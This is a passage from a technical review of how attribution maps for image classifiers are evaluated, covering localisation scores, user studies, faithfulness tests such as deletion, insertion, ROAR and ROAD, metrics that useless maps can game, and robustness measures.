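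Averages over the whole dataset hide most of this variation. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports 708 slices of meningioma, 1,426 of glioma and 930 of pituitary tumours. With these counts as weights, the overall figures imply a Pointing Game score of roughly 58% for meningioma with ordinary training, about eight times the pituitary score.

The study covers one dataset, one network design, one attribution method and one random seed. The random training crops could be as small as 8% of the image, so some probably contained no tumour but kept the tumour's label. This would push both networks towards using evidence other than the tumour.

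Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, report a similar gap for robust networks, which keep working when the input is noisy. Maps from these networks tend to look more sensible to people, but Nielsen and colleagues found that they were not generally more faithful. They compared an ordinary network, one trained on noisy images and a Bayesian one, using six attribution methods on small photographs and three kinds of medical image. Their faithfulness test adds a faint copy of the map to the image and measures how far accuracy falls. This is weaker evidence than the brain-tumour study, because a network built to withstand noise may lose less accuracy no matter what is added to its input.

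### Do well-localised maps help people?

An unfaithful map might still be worth having if it helps people work with a classifier. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether localisation scores predict this kind of usefulness.

They recruited 320 lay users online, about half to judge everyday ImageNet photographs and half to judge photographs from Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. Each user saw a photograph, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 classifier and the classifier's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Most users also saw one kind of visual aid throughout: a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbations, the three most similar training images of the predicted class, or a control map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. Each user answered 30 scored questions.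 A third of the 450 photographs in each set had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third had errors caused by deliberate, nearly invisible changes to the image.

| Users saw | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Also Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Also extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Also the control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
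| Also three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, so maps made from the classifier had no clear advantage over the control map, which was made without it. On dogs, users of extremal perturbations did significantly worse than users with no visual aid. The maps look better if the results are weighted by how often each kind of ordinary photograph occurs. On ImageNet, users with any of the three maps, including the control, then beat the classifier working alone by 6 to 8 points. About half of the largest gain came from the label and confidence score.

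Nguyen and colleagues then took the 150 correctly labelled photographs from each set and compared three localisation scores with the users' accuracy on the same photographs. The scores were the Pointing Game, IoU and weakly supervised localisation, which counts a hit if a box drawn around the thresholded map has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For every other combination of method and dataset, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at the highest correlation, 0.22, IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in users' accuracy.

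Some of this weakness comes from the design. With about 32 users per visual aid and 450 photographs, each pairing of a photograph and a map got only about two answers. An accuracy based on two answers is very noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero, so even a perfect score's correlation with it would have been well below 1. The correlations also compare photographs within one attribution method, so they don't show whether a method with a higher average score would help users more.

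Later work supports the main finding but is less pessimistic about maps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a classifier's output in three settings. Attribution maps helped people detect a biased classifier and learn how a classifier separated two similar kinds of leaf, but did not help them understand why a classifier kept confusing two species of fox. Scores on the deletion test also predicted usefulness poorly, and if anything the relation was negative, so the problem is not limited to localisation metrics.

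Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and concluded that automated metrics can't replace them, whether the metrics measure faithfulness or agreement with regions that people chose. Maps helped people most consistently when the task was to find bugs or biases in a model. In that task, the useful map often highlights the background, so some of the maps with the best record of helping people get the lowest localisation scores.

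Müller also describes the opposite danger. A method that puts its attribution on the object regardless of the model would earn high localisation scores, but it would also encourage trust in wrong predictions, because people tend to infer that the model is right when a map highlights an informative area.

### When localisation is worth measuring

Localisation metrics have an advantage over tests that remove pixels because they don't change the image or the model. Nielsen and colleagues explain that replacing pixels creates sharp contrasts that the model never learned to process, so its score may fall because of these contrasts rather than the loss of the original pixels. Retraining the model on the altered images avoids this problem, but the test then uses a different model from the one the map explains. Some attribution methods, such as occlusion, alter the image to make their maps, but scoring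 those maps with a localisation metric doesn't alter it further.

The metrics are also informative when researchers know that the background contains no useful information, as with the plain grey surfaces in CLEVR-XAI. This rules out the third and fourth cases in the table, so a low score is evidence against the method.

In some applications, the goal is for the map to overlap with the object. *ToNNO* (2024) turns a classifier's outputs on many slices of a medical scan into a three-dimensional heatmap, and uses it to outline structures without training on any outlines. The mask is the correct answer by definition in this task, so a map succeeds if it matches the mask. Faithfulness still matters indirectly, because a classifier that relies on a feature peculiar to one hospital's scans may produce poor outlines at another.

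### Evidence that would support the inference

Making the inference safe requires evidence about both the model and the attribution method.

Researchers need to show that the model depends on the object and not on the background. They can put the same object on many backgrounds and check that the output stays the same, then change the object on a fixed background and check that the output changes. They can also train a new network on images with the object covered, much as Wallis and Buvat predicted tumour type without the tumour. If the new network does no better than chance, the background probably offers little to learn. If it does well, researchers can't assume that the original model relies on the object, although it may. The cover can also leak information, because its shape and position reveal where the object was.

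To validate the attribution method, researchers need to show that the map changes when the evidence the model uses changes. Sarpong and Commey recommend a procedure that Bastings and colleagues developed for text. Researchers insert known words that reveal the label, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. Human annotations of the relevant words cannot replace this check because they don't show what the model relied on.

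The same idea would work for photographs. A researcher could train one network on ordinary images and another on images where a small coloured square in the corner always accompanies one class. They would then check that adding the square to other photographs changes the second network's answer, and that covering the object hardly affects it. Finally, they would make maps for both networks on the same photographs. A faithful method should highlight the object for the first network and the square for the second. A method that highlights the object both times would score perfectly against the object mask but fail this test.

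Passing would still leave some doubt, because a coloured square is compact and easy to highlight, whereas the shortcut in the brain-tumour slices may be spread over the anatomy of the whole head. Even when the model uses only the object, the mask can't show whether the map highlights the right part of it.

It is easier to report a separate faithfulness score alongside the localisation score, as Akter and colleagues recommend. But the result depends on which faithfulness score the researcher chooses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that existing faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the brain-tumour study, CGC improved faithfulness when measured by insertion but worsened it when measured by deletion.

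## How is faithfulness measured, and what does removing a feature mean?

Most faithfulness metrics use no object mask. They alter the input and check whether the output changes as the attribution map predicts. Their weak point is the alteration, because a test can't delete a pixel without replacing it, and the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best.

### The removal test

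The basic test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, then the next one, and so on, leaving earlier replacements in place.
3. Record the model's output for the class after each step.
4. Summarise the curve of outputs in one number, usually its mean or the area under it.

If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Only the order of the scores matters, so a map with scores of 9, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with scores of 3, 2 and 1.

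Pixel-flipping got its name from the binary images of Bach and colleagues, where removing a pixel meant flipping it to the other value. For colour photographs, Samek and colleagues replaced whole regions instead, a test now called region perturbation. They summarised the curve as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

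$x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, *L* is the number of steps, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. For a single image, AOPC is the original output minus the mean of the curve, so a higher score is better.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, which altered 15.7% of each image. They used random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the score. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP had the highest AOPC, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient. On one dataset of scenes, the gradient's ranking did worse than a random one.

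This order of removal is called most relevant first. The test can also run least relevant first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible.

Deletion and insertion are the most common versions today. Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first, usually by painting them black, and a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image, usually a blurred copy, and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a large area is good. *READ* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for video, points out that insertion is equivalent to removing the least relevant features first, provided the ranking and the replacement are the same. For example, inserting the top 30% of features gives the same input as removing the bottom 70%.

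The best ranking for insertion may not be the best for deletion. Suppose the output is max(*a*, *b*) + 0.4*c*, where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed. The best deletion order is *a*, *b*, *c*, because the output stays at 1 or more until both *a* and *b* are gone. The best insertion order is *a*, *c*, *b*, because *b* adds nothing once *a* is present. Many papers report insertion minus deletion as a single score, but no ranking of these three features is best on both.

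### Correlations and errors

A removal curve ignores how large the scores are. Other metrics compare their size with the size of the change in output. Faithfulness Correlation draws many random sets of features and computes

$$\operatorname{corr}_S \left( \sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S) \right)$$

where $a_i$ is the score of feature *i* and $x_S$ is the input with the features in set *S* replaced. Faithfulness Estimate does the same with one feature, or one small group, at a time.

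Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved that occlusion gets a perfect rank correlation when a test removes one feature at a time, because its scores are by definition the drops that the test measures. This supports Pereira and colleagues' suspicion that Feature Ablation scored 0.91 on Faithfulness Estimate because it resembles the metric.

Infidelity is an average squared error:

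$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I \left[ \Big( \sum_i I_i\, a_i - \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \Big)^2 \right]$$

Here *I* is a random change to the input. The formula multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature, so it treats the score as an effect per unit of change, like a gradient. Doubling every score in a map changes Infidelity but not the correlations.

For each input, Quantus' Sufficiency metric takes the other inputs with nearly the same attribution map and computes the share that get the same predicted class. It doesn't alter the input. In research on language models, sufficiency instead means the gap between the original output and the output when the model is given only the top-ranked words. Its counterpart, comprehensiveness, is the drop in output when those words are removed. Zhou and Shah note that this is the same quantity as AOPC.

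The table lists the twelve faithfulness metrics in Quantus and four common ones that the library doesn't list.

| Metric | Procedure | Better | In Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | replace pixels, most relevant first | low curve | yes |
| Region Perturbation | replace patches, most relevant first | large drop | yes |
| Selectivity | replace patches and take the area under the curve | low | yes |
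| IROF | replace whole segments of the image and take the area over the curve | high | yes |
| ROAD | replace pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours and record accuracy | low, most relevant first | yes |
| Faithfulness Correlation | compare summed scores with output drops for random sets | high | yes |
| Sensitivity-N | the same, for sets of several sizes | high | yes |
| Faithfulness Estimate | compare scores with output drops, one feature or group at a time | high | yes |
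| Monotonicity (Nguyen) | compare the size of each score with how much the output varies when the feature takes random values | high | yes |
| Monotonicity (Arya) | restore features from lowest score to highest and check that the output never falls | true | yes |
| Infidelity | squared error between predicted and actual change | low | yes |
| Sufficiency | check that inputs with similar maps get the same class | high | yes |
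| Deletion | replace pixels, most relevant first, and take the area under the curve | low | not by this name |
| Insertion | restore pixels, most relevant first | high | no |
| Average Drop | multiply the image by the map and measure the fall in output | low | no |
| ROAR | replace pixels in all images and retrain the model | low accuracy | no |

ROAR is the only metric in the table that requires retraining.

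A reasonable-sounding criterion can still produce a poor metric. Zhou and Shah tested a metric, related to Arya's Monotonicity, that restores words from least to most important and measures how steadily the output rises. Random rankings scored 0.60, higher than all six real methods, probably because a random ranking makes the output climb gradually, whereas a good one leaves it nearly flat until the last few words.

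### One function, two replacement values

Suppose a model computes *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. For the input (0.1, 1, 1), the output is 3.3. The gradient gives scores of 3, 2 and 1, so it ranks the features *a*, *b*, *c*. Gradient×input gives scores of 0.3, 2 and 1, so it ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. The table shows what happens when a deletion test removes the features in each order.

| Replacement value | Method | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Mean (lower is better) |
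|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gradient | 3.3, 3.0, 1.0, 0 | 1.83 |
| 0 | gradient×input | 3.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 1.23 |
| −2 | gradient | 3.3, −3.0, −9.0, −12 | −5.18 |
| −2 | gradient×input | 3.3, −2.7, −5.7, −12 | −4.28 |

Gradient×input ranks first when the replacement value is 0, and the gradient ranks first when it is −2. Both values occur in practice, because image software usually rescales pixels so that the average colour becomes 0 and black becomes roughly −2.

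The ranking under Faithfulness Estimate reverses in the same way. With 0 as the replacement value, gradient×input scores 1.00 and the gradient scores −0.41. With −2, they score 0.02 and 0.90. The gradient does better on Infidelity both times, because the gradient of a weighted sum exactly predicts the effect of any change to the inputs.

A feature's measured importance depends on the value that replaces it. Changing *a* from 0.1 to 0 lowers the model's output by 0.3, and changing it to −2 lowers the output by 6.3, so *a* matters little in the first case and more than any other feature in the second. Both answers are correct, because each replacement value defines a different question. For a weighted sum, the ideal order sorts the features by their weight times their distance from the replacement value. Integrated Gradients produces that order if its reference input equals the replacement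 value, so a test that paints pixels black favours methods that use a black reference.

Nielsen and colleagues raised the other problem, which is that the model may never have learned to process the altered input. If *a*, *b* and *c* were always between 0 and 1 during training, −2 is outside the range the model was trained on. This does no harm here because we know what the formula gives for any input, but a neural network's behaviour on such inputs is an arbitrary by-product of training.

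Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

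Some models, such as image transformers, allow a test to leave features out by dropping a patch or blocking the network's attention to it. *READ* tests both replacing patches and dropping them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the replacement strategy determined which of the top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, did better on deletion. The study chose blocking attention as the most principled option. This avoids adding anything to the scan, but a scan with missing patches may also be unfamiliar to a network trained on complete ones.

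### Eleven ways to replace a pixel

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, dated June 2024 and released in December 2025) is the most detailed study of replacement values. It begins by proving that, for models that are weighted sums, gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible deletion score if the test replaces features with zero. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the paper concludes that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

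The second result has the wrong sign. Adding noise between 0 and 1 raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so disturbing the feature with the largest weight first raises the output fastest. Ordering features by gradient therefore gives the worst deletion score, and would give the best only if the test subtracted the noise. The broader point still holds, because the ideal order depends on the weights alone when the test adds noise, and on the weights times the inputs when it sets features to zero.

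Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 11 kinds of replacement. These included black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The methods' deletion ranking varied greatly with the replacement, while their insertion ranking hardly changed, which seems like a reason to prefer insertion.

They argue that it isn't. For each altered image, they measured how far the network's internal features were from those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from an image whose pixels have all been replaced, and they suggest that it rewards whichever method makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. The rankings may therefore agree because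 the metrics all measure the same irrelevant property.

Deletion was just as unreliable on an image transformer as on the ResNet, and insertion was slightly less stable. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which earlier work had proposed to make the rankings consistent, didn't make them consistent across a wider range of replacements.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without making the image unusual for the network. None of the 11 replacements did both well, and the ones that removed the most information also produced the most unusual images. The network didn't treat several of them as empty, and confidently predicted a class from an image made entirely of replacement pixels.

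Filling the gap left by a removed feature with a realistic background from a generative model can give a faithful map a bad score. If a classifier recognises huskies by snow, a faithful map ranks the snow first. The test removes the snow, but the generative model paints in more. The classifier's output therefore stays high, which the test counts against the map.

Their remedy is to compute a separate replacement image for each network. They start from the average frequency content of the training images and adjust the image until the activations just before the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible. The network then has almost nothing to base a prediction on. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the claim that no single colour is neutral for every network.

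In their measurements, this replacement removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. They don't show that rankings based on it are more accurate, which would require a test where the evidence is known. They acknowledge that the optimisation can end in a poor solution. Laboratories that use different networks would also no longer share a replacement value, which would make their scores harder to compare.

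### Retraining the model: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network on altered images. In their method, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), researchers make an attribution map for every training and test image and replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues repeated this with 10% to 90% of the pixels replaced and trained five networks each time, on 540 altered datasets in all.

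A small test on artificial data shows the benefit of retraining. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and Hooker and colleagues used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

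Hooker and colleagues recognise that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains, but they argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy stays high, that is weaker evidence that the original model didn't use those pixels. The classifier that recognises cows by the grass is an example. If ROAR removes the grass from every photograph, the retrained network learns to recognise the cows themselves, and accuracy stays high. The faithful map scores badly because the data contained a second clue that the original model didn't use. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect such redundancy as a sharp drop in accuracy once the last clue is removed, but this requires the map to rank the unused clue fairly high.

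### Hiding the gaps: ROAD

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn the class from the pattern of removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task where the class is the side of the image an object is on, left or right. A good map marks the object, the test replaces it with a flat colour, and the new network learns to predict the class from the position of the flat patch. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a poor score.

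Rong and colleagues found the same leak in real data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a map had selected. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When some neighbours are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the replaced pixels by their smoothness.

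Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
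| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows led them to drop retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

This is a large improvement in consistency, but the eight methods were all variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so it may not hold for a more varied set. Two tests can also agree because they share a bias. ROAD's replacement probably has a mild form of the husky problem, since it fills a gap in the snow with the average of the surrounding pixels, which is white. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD can't be used on tables or text, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

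Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both tests. They ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two control maps that do not depend on the model. One removed random pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle. With half of each image gone, networks retrained on images missing scattered pixels reached 71% accuracy, while those retrained on images missing a rectangle reached 28%. A network can infer scattered pixels from their surroundings, but it cannot recover a bird's head when the whole head is removed. ROAR therefore gives compact maps better scores, whether or not they depend on the model.

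Because of the same bias, blurring a map can improve its score. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Song and colleagues stress that blurring cannot add information about the model. It could still make a noisy ranking more usable, so some of the improvement may be justified, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the random rectangle.

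They also construct a case where a map with no information about the model gets the best possible ROAR score. The input has two random bits, and the label is the first bit. An accurate map points to whichever bit the model uses. A processed map that always points to the first bit gets a better average score, because removing that bit always removes the information about the label. ROAR in effect rewards maps that identify what predicts the label in the data, which may differ from what the model used.

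### A map of almost nothing

Average Drop is the clearest example of a metric on which a useless attribution map can score well. The test multiplies the image by the map, which darkens low-scoring regions, and measures the percentage fall in the class score. If the score rises, the drop counts as zero. Average Increase is the share of images for which the score rises.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built Fake-CAM to exploit this. Its map is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map leaves the image almost unchanged, so the class score barely changes. The table compares Fake-CAM with Grad-CAM and two of its successors on VGG-16, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

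| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.5 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 20.1 | 8.8 | 36.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks in the study and the best Average Increase on four, but it ranked last on Deletion every time. Insertion was less reliable, since Fake-CAM beat Grad-CAM by a wide margin on VGG-16. Nearly all pixels in Fake-CAM's map have the same value, so the software restores them in an essentially arbitrary order, and that order scored better than Grad-CAM's.

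Poppi and colleagues propose ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus Average Drop, one minus the map's complexity, and the map's coherency, which is how little the map changes when the method explains the masked image. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any part is, so Fake-CAM scores 0.01 out of 100. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the same reason for combining metrics, which is that a map made entirely of ones gets the best Average Drop. Combining metrics stops such a map from scoring well by penalising maps that cover a lot of the image, but a model may really use that much of it.

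Changing the model can also raise a faithfulness score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly increased comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This was possible because text with words removed looks unlike ordinary text, so the model can behave differently on it.

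### Methods built to win

If a good map is defined as one with a steep deletion curve, one could search for the map with the steepest curve, and several recent methods do something close to this. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) searches for a Grad-CAM-like formula that suits whichever metric the user picks. *PhaseWin* (2026) searches for the best order of image regions, and *Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce such an order.

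The most direct attempt is Ra-NEM, from *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, October 2026). It trains a second network that reads the classifier's internal activations and outputs a map. Each training step picks a random number *k*, keeps the *k* highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with black, a blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to make the original class more probable. Because every *k* is equally likely, this amounts to maximising the area under the insertion curve. Picking the top *k* pixels is all-or-nothing and gives no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before ranking and uses a smooth approximation to train.

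On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 for insertion minus deletion across four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG-16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes loses because it predicts each map in one pass, without testing it on the image. The single pass also makes it much faster, at about 4 milliseconds per map compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

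They defend their use of the metric by pointing out that Ra-NEM trains with three kinds of replacement and a random number of pixels, so it isn't tied to one setting. They also show that, on one network, it beats RISE and Integrated Gradients whether the test replaces pixels with noise, black or a blur. But Ra-NEM trained on these same three replacements, so the results are little evidence of how it would do with a fourth.

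Zhou and Shah optimised these curves directly for text in 2022, although Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so before their own work. Zhou and Shah built a ranking one word at a time, trying every remaining word in the next position and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film reviews averaging 19 words, the resulting rankings scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the existing methods. The search was also slightly faster than LIME.

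The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies it to explanation scores, arguing that a score valid for the first methods can lose its validity as researchers build new methods to raise it. For instance, a search might find pixels whose removal confuses the network for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

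Zhou and Shah looked for this kind of overfitting and found little. Their rankings did well on average on related metrics they hadn't optimised, and kept their lead when shuffled slightly. This is encouraging, but a photograph has thousands of times as many pixels as a review has words, so a search has far more opportunities to exploit odd behaviour.

If faithfulness is defined as a steep curve, there is no reason to use a method that produces a flatter one, so optimising the metric directly isn't cheating as long as the paper is open about it. Zhou and Shah describe this as a duality, in which every metric defines a method that scores best on it and every method defines a metric on which it scores best.

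When an attribution method optimises a faithfulness metric, its score on that metric shows only how well the optimisation worked. The method can optimise the metric directly because the metric uses only the model and the input, and the method has both. A classifier can't optimise its test accuracy in the same way, because the test labels are withheld from it. Evidence that an optimised map is faithful has to come from something that wasn't available to the method.

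Zhou and Shah ran a planted-text test like the one Bastings and colleagues developed. When they added a telltale sentence to the reviews of only one class, 92% of the planted words were among their method's top-ranked words, compared with 84% for LIME. When both classes had telltale sentences, the figure fell to 67%, below LIME's 72%. They attribute this to a mismatch with the metric, because removing the words that reveal one class doesn't insert the words that reveal the other.

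## How are robustness and complexity measured, and are they always virtues?

Most robustness metrics change the input slightly and measure how much the attribution map changes. A complexity metric measures how widely a single map spreads its attribution. Neither kind has to remove features, which avoids the problem of choosing a replacement value. But a method that puts all its attribution on the top left pixel of every image would score perfectly on both, even though its maps contain no information about the model.

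### Measuring how much a map changes

Let $a(x)$ be the attribution map for input $x$. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define Max-Sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a distance *r* of the input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|a(x') - a(x)\|$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. The software can't check every nearby input, so it draws some at random and keeps the largest change it finds. Avg-Sensitivity takes the average change instead.

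The Local Lipschitz Estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divides the change in the map by the change in the input:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser to search for the worst nearby input. It could evaluate up to 200 candidates for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slower. For one photograph of a dog, the search found a nearly invisible change that moved the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. Tiny changes make little sense for a table of criminal records in which most columns are categories, so they compared each row with similar real rows.

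Random sampling is a much weaker test than this search. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a handful of noisy copies will almost certainly miss the change that affects the map most, and the sampled maximum is only a lower bound on the true one. This may be why Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity rank methods almost identically. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used ten samples per image and found rank correlations of 0.91 and 1.00 between the two metrics on ImageNet. If ten random changes all affect the map by about the same amount, the largest effect is close to the average.

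Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed three metrics based on proportional changes. Relative Input Stability is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \frac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)} \right\|}{\max\left( \left\| \frac{x - x'}{x} \right\|, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$$

The inner divisions are done feature by feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. The other two metrics differ from this one only in the denominator.

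| Metric | Change in the map | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Sensitivity | largest | not divided |
| Avg-Sensitivity | average | not divided |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | largest | change in the input |
| Relative Input Stability | largest, as a proportion | proportional change in the input |
| Relative Representation Stability | largest, as a proportion | proportional change in a hidden layer's activations |
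| Relative Output Stability | largest, as a proportion | change in the raw class scores |

Lower scores are better for all six metrics in the table. Quantus lists two more robustness metrics, Consistency and Continuity. Consistency checks whether inputs with similar maps get the same predicted label, so it doesn't measure how a map responds to a small change. Continuity is meant to capture the strongest variation in the map between nearly identical inputs. The version used in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) shifts the input sideways in 20 steps, fills the gap with black and computes a correlation across the steps. Shifting an image changes it far more than adding faint noise does, so Continuity may favour different methods from the other six.

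Robustness in an explanation is only desirable if the model's output stays about the same, but the formulas for Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate don't check this. They rely on the change to the input being small. Agarwal and colleagues discard any nearby input that gets a different predicted class. This is a loose condition, because with two classes the probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the prediction. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, score maps that explain how uncertain a prediction is. Uncertainty is continuous, so they needed a different condition. They make 50 altered copies of each input and keep those whose uncertainty differs from the original's by less than 0.05.

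Dividing by the map's own scores creates a further problem. A pixel whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, although nobody looking at the map would notice. Maps with many scores near zero should therefore do badly on the relative metrics. The image results from LATEC, Klein and colleagues' benchmark of 17 attribution methods, fit this pattern. The five methods with the simplest maps ranked between 11th and 15th on all three relative metrics, while Expected Gradients, which had the most complex maps, came first on all three. Integrated Gradients, one of the five methods with the simplest maps, ranked first on Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate, so whether it counts as robust depends on whether the metric uses absolute or proportional changes.

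### Maps that ignore the model

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a "vacuous constant explanation", the same map for every input, gets the best possible Max-Sensitivity score. Stassin and colleagues confirmed this by comparing nine real methods with control maps made from random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed blob at the image centre, using 2,000 photographs from each of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The blob came first on Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity.

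The edge detector scored among the best methods on the Local Lipschitz Estimate. Stassin and colleagues consider this incoherent, since noise creates new edges, and recommend the other two metrics. But the score may make sense, because an edge detector does the same simple arithmetic everywhere. A small change in the image can therefore only cause a proportionate change in its map, whereas a network's gradient can change abruptly. If so, the metric worked as designed, and the result is another example of a robust map that ignores the model.

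Real methods can benefit in a similar way. Schiller and colleagues tested five attribution methods on a table of wines with 11 features. A sampling version of SHAP had the best Relative Input Stability, 4.5, compared with 24 to 26 for the gradient-based methods and LRP. But when they repeated the calculation on the same wine with a different random seed, SHAP's two feature rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.005.

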